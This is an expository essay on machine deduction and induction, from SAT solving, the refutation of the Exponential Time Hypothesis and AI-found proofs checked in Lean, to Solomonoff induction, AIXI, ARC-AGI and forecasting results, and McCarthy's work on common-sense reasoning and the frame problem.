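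Propositional logic is simpler because it has no "all" or "some", only statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether any combination of true and false makes a formula true. A computer can always solve it by trying every combination, but n statements have 2^n combinations. Deduction can be turned into SAT because a conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true together. Ana's case has four statements (late, damaged, fine, may borrow) and so 16 combinations, each of which makes at least one sentence false.

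SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem with quickly checkable solutions into SAT. "Efficiently" here means in polynomial time, where the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The Polytechnic's *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (2021) gives verifying a circuit and scheduling a college's exams as examples of problems that can be translated into SAT. If anyone found a polynomial-time method for SAT, every problem with quickly checkable solutions would have one, and P would equal NP. Most specialists believe no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

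NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and many real cases are much easier. The Polytechnic describes a technique called unit propagation. If all but one part of an "or" sentence are false, the remaining part must be true, so the solver can fill it in without guessing. In Ana's case, the solver starts by assuming that she may borrow. Then she owes no fine, so the book was neither late nor damaged. This contradicts the librarian's memory, so the solver has its answer without trying any of the 16 combinations.

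### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Even if P and NP differ, SAT might still have a method that is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that it does not. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the version in which each "or" sentence has at most three parts. It states that for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in time 2^(εn). The best known methods took time of about 1.31^n, which for 100 variables means about 5 × 10^11 operations, compared with 10^30 for 2^n. If the hypothesis is true, no improvement can bring the base arbitrarily close to 1.

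The Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats any exponential lower bound on 3-SAT, and Anthropic published its own a few hours later. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a blog post by Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), presented OpenAI's proof as the week's big news. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input. Both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October. OpenAI checked its proof by computer the next day, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, told AFP that he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo, interviewed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), wished that the discovery had come from a human who could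 explain their thinking.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the algorithm turns a formula into a network in which every node connects to every other, each connection carries a string of bits, and each node holds a table of numbers. The number of satisfying combinations is then a sum over all possible bit strings, which is far too long to compute directly. The algorithm rewrites parts of the sum as additions and subtractions of terms that each take little computation, merges groups of nodes, and repeats this on the merged network. Each round lowers the exponent by a constant factor.

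The resulting time is 2 to a power that grows like n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With constants left out and logarithms taken to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and about 0.31 when n is 2^1024.

The algorithm therefore has no practical use. Majdoddin calculated that, for counting all the solutions to problems with as many "or" sentences as variables, it overtakes the best earlier methods at about 2^33,858 sentences. Majdoddin's improvements brought this down to 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). OpenAI's algorithm has an even higher crossover point. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* warned that the discovery might one day endanger encryption. These algorithms can't do that, because no cipher in use leads to a formula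 anywhere near these sizes. A better algorithm might, but Majdoddin also proved that a wide class of methods built like Anthropic's cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, so a usable one would need another new idea.

The refutation matters more in theory. GeekWeek cites an estimate by Anthropic that more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis, usually to show that some other problem has no fast solution. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) found that many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form if researchers assume an older, weaker conjecture from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network of n points exactly once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out any method whose running time has an exponent that grows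 more slowly than √n, or n^0.5. The 1990 conjecture still rules out exponents that grow as n^0.49 or n^0.499.

Some results changed, including one about Cluster Editing, the problem of sorting items into groups by altering at most k judgements about which pairs belong together. Researchers had used the hypothesis to rule out an algorithm that takes less than exponential time in k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) provides one. P versus NP remains open because the new algorithms for 3-SAT are still far slower than polynomial time.

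### How learned guesses shrink the search

Machine deduction improved enormously between 2000 and 2026 because programs learned to make good guesses about what to try next in a proof, not because of a faster way to solve 3-SAT. Given a half-finished proof, a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics can suggest the next step, much as a mathematician would.

In the earlier 15-step proof, with 20 possible steps at each point, a model that picks the right step four times out of five will get all fifteen right with probability 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. It should therefore find the proof after about 28 attempts, whereas a blind search might have to go through 3 × 10^19 chains. If one of the steps is so unusual that the model proposes it only once in a thousand tries, it needs about 23,000 attempts, which a computer can still make easily.

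A model can also guess intermediate results, which mathematicians call lemmas. Two good lemmas can split the 15-step proof into three five-step proofs. Even a blind search for all three would cover only 3 × 20^5 chains, or 9.6 million. The General Problem Solver similarly divided goals into subgoals, but its programmers had to tell it how to divide them.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that each step has one right answer, while real research is messier. But the numbers from real searches are similarly small. When Claude worked on a problem about the Riemann zeta function in the summer of 2026, Anthropic counted about 650 ideas tried, with some 60 copies of the model helping and 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. With 20 options per step, 650 blind attempts wouldn't cover every chain of three steps. Scientific American reports that for another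 proof, OpenAI told its model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, partly because agents that communicate let fewer false proofs through.

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests in the same article that some problems were easier than they looked. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. This may explain some of the successes, but not Claude Opus 4.6's solution to a problem about cycles in networks, which the well-known computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working on for several weeks. Knuth (2026), in *Claude's Cycles*, called this a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

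### What a proof checker adds

In the example above, the model fails 27 times for every success, and the failures may look as convincing as the proof. A proof checker such as Lean can tell them apart. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematics so exactly that a computer can verify every step. The check doesn't depend on how the author came up with a step, so the model can make wild guesses, and the wrong ones only waste time.

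The need for this became obvious in October 2026. On the 6th, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the 372 were roughly one in eleven. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Human readers can easily miss a sign error, but Lean will not accept a proof that depends on one. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, and mathematicians had to read the arguments in the rest.

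A machine-checked proof can still prove a different statement from the one intended. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, on another result of that autumn, explains that Lean confirms the statement in its own files, which may not capture everything in the accompanying paper. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean version of OpenAI's work on 3-SAT establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis, but a person had to compare the two statements to know that.

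Writing proofs out for Lean used to be slow work for human specialists, but models can now do much of it. NDTV reports that in September 2026 Claude, working largely on its own, completed a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A person no longer has to translate each subject into logical sentences, which removes much of the labour that kept provers narrow.

### The Riemann hypothesis

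The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points on one particular line. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be. Mathematicians had already proved many other theorems by assuming the hypothesis.

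Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. If each line were a step with only two options, a blind search would face 2^17,000,000 possibilities, a number with about five million digits.

Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day. To guard against proving the wrong statement, they used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and the statements matched, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Separate checkers then went through the proof itself. The specialists also confirmed that it used no unproven assumptions, and Michael Rubinstein of the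 University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). According to Understanding AI, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time.

In a letter quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that he planned to combine two quite different ideas, which already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the right place to apply them. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him and made dozens of advances that amazed him. So Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did much of the inventing as well as the deducing. McCarthy's colour trick for the checkerboard is a very small example of the same kind of invention.

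Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that this one looked completely different to him at first glance. James Maynard, also at Oxford, was delighted that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. McCarthy anticipated something like this in 2004. He wrote that if logic led to human-level AI, people would end up understanding how to represent the knowledge it needs, whereas a learning system might reach the same performance without giving them that understanding.

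Mathematics suits deductive reasoning by machine unusually well, because its premises are explicit and a program can check the result. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody can list all the premises needed to plan a wedding, and a proof checker such as Lean cannot verify that guests seated together will get along.

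## Inductive reasoning by machine

No program can check an inductive conclusion the way a proof checker checks a proof, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations, and these rules give different predictions about what comes next.

Most people would continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number is double the one before. But the formula (n³ − 3n² + 8n)/6 also gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 when n is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 15. It calculates the largest number of pieces that n − 1 straight cuts can make of a cake, so three cuts can make up to eight pieces and four can make up to 15. Adding a suitable multiple of (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) to the formula can produce any other fifth number, because this product is zero for the first four values of n and 24 for the fifth. Adding it once gives 39.

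A learner therefore needs a preference among rules before it sees any data. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes the usual view in philosophy and machine learning that every such preference helps in some circumstances and hurts in others. A learner that favours doubling will do well with bacteria in a dish and badly with cakes. This is a minor problem for the makers of a narrow program, who know the field and can build in a suitable preference, but a serious one for anyone who wants a machine to cope with domains its makers didn't foresee.

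### Solomonoff's preference for short programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth conference, proposed a preference among rules that was meant to work for every problem. He treated each possible rule as a computer program that prints a sequence, and gave each program a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the program. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves it.

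The weight of an observed sequence x is then a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that b comes next is M(xb)/M(x), which is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print b next.

Suppose the program for doubling takes 10 bits and the program for the cake formula takes 18. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/262,144, so the odds are 2^8, or 256 to 1, in favour of doubling. If these were the only two programs, the next number would be 16 with probability 256/257, or 99.6%. If it turned out to be 15, that would rule out the doubling program and leave only the cake formula.

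The full sum also includes programs that print 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then zeros for ever. These programs fit the data, but they count for less because they need extra bits to specify where the doubling stops and what follows. The method therefore favours a future that resembles the past but does not rule out a different one.

It also comes with a guarantee. Suppose each prediction receives a penalty of minus the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is zero for a certain and correct prediction, one bit for a 50% prediction, and three bits for a prediction of one in eight. Sterkenburg shows in two lines that the total penalty of a weighted mixture can exceed that of any rule in it by at most minus the logarithm of that rule's weight. With Solomonoff's weights, this limit is the length of the rule's program in bits. If doubling is the right rule, the mixture's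 total penalty is at most 10 bits, the same as for ten 50% predictions, even if the sequence continues for a million terms.

### Why no computer can use it exactly

To calculate M(x), a computer would have to find every program that prints x. Some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and there is no general way to recognise them. Running more programs for longer can raise the estimate of M(x), but there is no general way to tell how far it still is below the true value.

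No program, however clever, can learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal logic of induction. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can generate a sequence that the first never learns to predict. At each step, the second program runs the predictor and writes down whichever bit it rated less likely, or a 0 if it rated both the same. The predictor therefore never gives more than a 50% chance to the bit that comes next.

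Another problem is that the weights depend on the programming language, because the length of a program does. In a language with a built-in instruction for cutting cakes, the cake formula might take only 6 bits and doubling 10, making the odds 16 to 1 in favour of 15. Solomonoff's defenders reply that a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. That is true, but a translator of 200 bits could easily outweigh a difference of 8 when the data are only four numbers. Bennett (2025) goes further in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, arguing that with a suitable choice of machine, any program comes out as optimal on a well-known measure of intelligence built on the same idea. Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff's method provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.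 These objections seem to refute the claim that Solomonoff found the one correct preference, but they do less to weaken the more modest idea that short rules are usually a good bet.

### AIXI, which also acts

Solomonoff's method only predicts sequences. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), Hutter combined it with a way to choose actions. The resulting agent became known as AIXI. In each cycle it performs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its task is to maximize the sum of its future rewards.

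AIXI treats its surroundings as an unknown program. It starts with all possible programs, weighted by 2^(−length), and drops each one that contradicts what has happened so far. For every possible plan, it works out the future rewards under each remaining program and averages them by weight. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

In a simple example, AIXI has one button that always gives 5 points and another that it has never pressed. Only two programs fit its experience. In a 20-bit program the new button gives nothing, and in a 22-bit program it gives 10 points every time. The shorter program is four times as likely, so pressing the new button gives 2 points on average. If one round is left, AIXI takes the safe 5. If ten rounds are left, the safe button would bring 50 points in total. Trying the new button first has a 1/5 chance of bringing 100 points and a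 4/5 chance of bringing 45, because AIXI would go back to the safe button after losing one round. The average is 56, so AIXI tries the new button. AIXI explores without being programmed to be curious, because trying things out raises its expected score whenever enough time remains to use what it learns.

Hutter argued that most problems in AI fit this pattern. To play chess, for instance, AIXI would first have to learn the rules from its rewards. He described it as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", though he admitted that it was difficult to prove this rigorously, or even to settle in what sense it was true. He knew that no computer could run AIXI, because it contains Solomonoff's sum, and his later review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm.

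Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits, runs each for at most t steps per cycle, and takes the best of the actions they output. Choosing the best action is the hard part because a bad program may greatly overestimate its rewards, so Hutter's system accepts a program's estimate of its own success only with a proof that the estimate is not too high. The system does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits of length and time.

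The running time is of the order t × 2^l per cycle. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, programs of 100 bits, which is only as much data as about 12 letters of ordinary computer text. A computer going through 10^13 programs a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2000, would take about 4 billion years just to list them, and the system would have to go through them again in every cycle. Doubling the computer's speed would allow programs only one bit longer in the same time.

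This is weaker evidence than it seems that general intelligence needs far more computing power. Hutter showed that general induction can be defined exactly, which was far from obvious, but he did not show that useful induction needs anything like these resources. The calculation takes 4 billion years because it assumes almost nothing about the rule, so every string of 100 bits has to count as a possible one. A program that assumes the rule is a cubic formula can find the one that fits 1, 2, 4, 8 in a few dozen operations. It will then predict 15, which is right if the numbers are the most pieces a cake can be cut into with successive straight cuts, but wrong if they double each time. Bennett notes that people have since built working approximations of AIXI, which are less general but faster.

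### What learning programs did around 2000

The designers of practical learning programs built in assumptions by choosing a family of rules in advance, and the program searched that family for the rule that best fitted the examples. A program for detecting credit-card fraud might receive twenty facts about each purchase and learn how much weight to give each one. It could do this well from thousands of past cases, but people had already done part of the induction by choosing the facts, and the program could not discover that fraud depended on anything else.

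Neural networks could represent a wider range of rules, and the standard way to train them was backpropagation. The method compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight a little.

The smallest possible case has two weights in a row, 2 and 3, and an input of 1. The output is 2 × 3 = 6, but suppose it should be 10. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times that increase, because the second weight multiplies it by 3. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by only twice that increase. Backpropagation adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output and to the error, which is 4. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 2.6 and 3.4, and the output becomes 8.84. After a few more rounds, the output is very close to 10.

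Bostrom remarked that backpropagation did not scale well, a reasonable belief at the time. Backpropagation passes a correction backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If every layer halves it, less than a millionth is left after twenty layers, so the early layers learn almost nothing. Larger networks also needed more examples and more computing power than researchers had.

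The judgement was badly wrong as a forecast. Researchers found network designs that pass the correction through many layers without losing it, and they took training examples from the web. Bennett gives most of the credit to hardware. Companies had developed chips that draw computer game graphics by doing many simple calculations at once, which training a network also requires. Search tends to go one step at a time, so it gains less from such chips. OpenAI used backpropagation and a vast amount of compute to train GPT-3 (2020), which had 175 billion weights. Developers still train language models by backpropagation.

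Bennett thought these networks needed too many examples. He wrote in 2025 that models like GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", because a novel case by definition has few examples. There are tests for this prediction.

### Finding the rule of a puzzle

The best-known tests are the ARC-AGI series, which the researcher François Chollet began. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle in the early versions consists of grids of at most 30 by 30 squares, in ten colours. Two to six pairs of grids show a "before" and an "after". The shapes might fall to the bottom, for example, or all but the largest might disappear. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Guessing is hopeless, since even a 10-by-10 grid has 10^100 possible colourings, and practice on one puzzle doesn't reveal the rule of the next.

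This is close to the problem of 1, 2, 4, 8, because many rules fit a few pairs of grids and the solver has to pick the one a person would find natural. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both work this way, but ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, still the latest version in late 2026, the solver has to produce its own examples by trying things out, as AIXI does with its buttons.

ARC Prize listed these scores, among others, on 20 November 2026:

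| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

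The best models score close to the maximum on all three tests, and Bennett's claim of "always" held for little more than a year. The results in the lower rows are more puzzling. For example, Inkling 2 Small finds almost every rule in ARC-AGI-1 but makes almost no progress in the games.

The low scores are partly due to the scoring method. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed, then squaring the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%. A model could solve every level and still score only 7.8% if it always took about 3.6 times as many actions as people did. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games slowly before they solved them efficiently, but found that once a leading model understands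 how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Low scores therefore mostly mean that the model didn't find the rules.

Memory explains another part, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with settings that kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material. The effect persists in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that with the standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. Gemini 4 Argon's score rises to 97.5% when it can keep its reasoning.

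Much smaller systems have improved too. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition in which programs must work offline. The 2025 winner solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced a winning score of 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative, and three other teams passed 85%. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether a system can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

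### Do the models only recognise what they have seen?

Sceptics object that a language model is trained on so much data that few puzzles are really new to it. It may match a puzzle to thousands of similar ones and reuse the kind of rule that usually works, without inferring anything from the examples.

ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden, so nobody can memorise those, as ARC Prize (2026) points out in announcing a prize for ARC-AGI-3. That rules out the crudest version of the objection, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, and there is some evidence that this has happened. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning uses for testing. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, improved much less over Opus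 4.8 on Witness than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have inferred them from that game. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of the same kind, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

Researchers at Duke University and ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with software tailored by hand to one ARC-AGI-3 game. The model scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Most of the relevant intelligence came from the people who tailored the software, as Voss would have expected.

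CompressARC, a small neural network built by Isaac Liao and colleagues, tests how far induction can get without prior training. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving and searches for the shortest description of the grids, a practical method related to Solomonoff's. According to ARC Prize, it solved between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A preference for short descriptions is therefore enough to find a fair number of rules from a few examples, but far from enough to match the large models.

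Cognizant's researchers trained a network with 75 million weights, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, on ARC puzzles alone. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one processor. It solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general induction, since a small network can solve most of the public set after a few hours of training on similar puzzles. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence, but that may soon change. Faisal reports that a similarly small network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition.

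The strongest evidence against the objection is how the best models play. One of the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the maze-like game with guards compared predictions with what happened on the screen, so that Astra could correct its picture of the game. A player who only recalled a familiar rule would not need to do this. Astra also used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, too few for much blind trial and error.

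The objection also separates memory from induction too sharply. Every learner needs a preference among rules, and trained models, like people, get theirs from experience. Someone who has never seen a particular video game still expects keys to open doors. Relying on old patterns becomes a weakness when the learner can't abandon them, as happened with Opus 5 on the unfamiliar combination of rules. That result is from July 2026, and models have become much stronger since then, but improvements on a public test format don't replace repeating Ning's experiment.

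### Forecasting

Questions about the future are a good way to rule out memorised answers, because nobody has the answers yet. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus launched FutureEval, which uses such questions in a continuing comparison of AI systems with human forecasters (Metaculus, 2026). Forecasters give probabilities for events in fields such as science, health and geopolitics. This requires much messier induction than a grid puzzle does. To estimate how likely a strike is to end within a month, a forecaster might look up how long similar strikes have lasted, but has to decide which strikes count as similar.

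Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' scores against the professionals were:

| Period | Bots' score (0 is a tie) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

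The scores are based on logarithms, like the penalty in Solomonoff's guarantee. A score of −20 means roughly that when the professionals gave 60% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would give 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time (p = 0.935), so the result is effectively a tie. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

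The best individual human forecasters still outperform the best bots. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are also much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. But in 2025 de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, and by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had found in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, and a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

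Much of this success may still come from patterns in what the bots have read, such as how often governments miss their deadlines. That is hardly an objection in forecasting, because induction means using past cases to judge a new one, and professional forecasters do the same.

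## Common sense and the joining of deduction with induction

Around 2000, many researchers thought machines lacked common-sense reasoning, the ability that joins deduction with induction. It is everyday inference from incomplete knowledge, where nobody has settled in advance which facts matter and the reasoner may have to take a conclusion back. A forecaster needs it, for example, to decide which past strikes resemble the current one. Induction from past cases may yield a rule, such as "most strikes end within a month", but the rule can't be used to judge whether this strike is typical. Deduction can apply the rule reliably, but only after somebody has chosen it as a premise.

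In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy called the circumstances in which people reason like this the "common sense informatic situation". He contrasted it with a bounded situation, in which a person decides beforehand what to take into account. For example, an astronomer calculating a comet's orbit may use Newton's law of gravity and ignore the gas the comet gives off. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. McCarthy thought that almost all AI programs worked in bounded situations, and that using probabilities did not change this, because somebody still had to fix the list of possibilities. A medical program could calculate the odds of ten kinds of bacteria, but it would never consider the possibility that the laboratory had swapped two samples unless its makers had put that on the list.

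One of his examples was an exam question about finding a building's height with a barometer. The expected answer is to read the air pressure at the bottom and the top, then multiply the difference by the ratio of the density of mercury to that of air. For a 100-metre tower, the mercury drops by about 9 millimetres. But a student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, which would take about four and a half seconds, or lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody could list in advance every fact about strings, shadows and janitors that an examiner might need. A student also has to know that buildings have roofs to apply the law of falling bodies.

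### A trip that goes wrong

Suppose Marta's train leaves at 9:00 and takes an hour and a half. She concludes that she will arrive at 10:30, although she hasn't checked that the driver is well or that the bridges are standing. She assumes by default that the train will run, because trains in the timetable normally do.

At 9:10 the train still hasn't come, and Marta withdraws her conclusion. Her premises are still true, since the timetable lists the train and such trains normally run.

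Next she looks for a cause by abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best accounts for an observation. A delay would explain the missing train, but then other passengers would be waiting, and the platform is empty. She might be on the wrong platform, but the number matches her ticket. A strike would explain both the missing train and the lack of passengers, and she now remembers a headline about railway pay, which she had no reason to connect with her trip when she read it. A public holiday would explain both too, so she checks the news on her phone and finds that there is a strike.

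She then makes a new plan. A bus leaves at 9:40 and takes two hours, and the office is ten minutes' walk from the bus station, so she can be there at 11:50. She reaches this conclusion by deduction, but it depends on a new default assumption that the bus will have room for her. She knows by induction from earlier strikes that buses fill up, so she had better buy a ticket at once. Her colleagues may also be stuck, so she should ring to ask whether the meeting is still on.

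Ordinary deduction can't represent Marta changing her mind, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy therefore worked on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which it can. In his version, circumscription, a programmer writes the rule as "a train in the timetable runs unless it is abnormal", and the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. Before the news of the strike, no known fact requires the 9:00 to be abnormal, so the program concludes that it will run. Once the program is told that there is a strike and that trains don't run during strikes, the 9:00 has to be abnormal, and the program no longer concludes that it will run.

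Defaults also spare people from having to list every precondition of an action. For example, passengers must wear clothes to travel by air, but travel agents don't mention this. McCarthy called the difficulty of listing every precondition the qualification problem.

### What stays the same

A program planning Marta's bus trip needs a rule for what happens when she buys a ticket, such as "after buying a ticket, a person has a ticket". The program cannot deduce from this rule that Marta still has her suitcase, that the meeting is still at noon or that the bus station is where it was, because no premise covers whether buying a ticket changes these things. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem, which is how to avoid stating everything that an event leaves unchanged.

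A program with 200 kinds of event and 5,000 facts could need up to a million statements like "buying a ticket does not move the bus station", which would take far too long to write out. The obvious remedy is another default, that whatever is true stays true unless something changes it. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale showed that this is harder to get right than it looks. Their example involved a gun, but the same problem arises with a bus ticket. Suppose Marta has a ticket, waits twenty minutes and then tries to board a bus whose driver lets on anyone with a ticket. In the sensible version, she keeps the ticket while she waits, and the only change is that she gets on the bus. In another version, the ticket vanishes while she waits, and she stays on the pavement. That version also contains only one change, so keeping changes to a minimum does not favour the sensible one.

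One repair was to list everything that can change each fact. If Marta can lose her ticket only by handing it over, dropping it or having it stolen, and none of these has happened, then she still has it. But if passengers start to keep tickets on their phones, somebody has to rewrite the list to include a flat battery. McCarthy wanted people to be able to add a new fact without reworking the old ones, a property he called elaboration tolerance. He explored the idea through about 25 variations of a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. In one variation, a missionary can walk on water, a change that a person can understand from a single sentence.

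By 2004 McCarthy considered the frame problem "significantly solved" within his own formalism, though he was not entirely satisfied with how it handled continuous change or simultaneous events. His solution works once somebody has chosen the facts. It does not help a machine with a million beliefs work out that a railway strike may affect Marta's colleagues but not the contents of her suitcase. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett considered this the deeper problem. Checking every belief after every piece of news would take too long, but to skip the irrelevant ones, a machine seems to need to have identified them already.

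### Cyc, or writing it all down

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a machine the knowledge that people take for granted. Its staff typed in common sense as logical sentences, for example that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat hoped that with enough of this knowledge the program could read ordinary text and learn the rest itself. In 1995 he reported that the work had taken about a hundred person-years and produced roughly a million hand-written axioms.

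Cyc's staff soon found that common-sense statements contradict one another when they are all stored together. For example, vampires don't exist, but in the novel *Dracula* they do. The staff therefore divided the knowledge into contexts, called microtheories, each of which only had to be internally consistent. McCarthy had been working on a logic of contexts for similar reasons.

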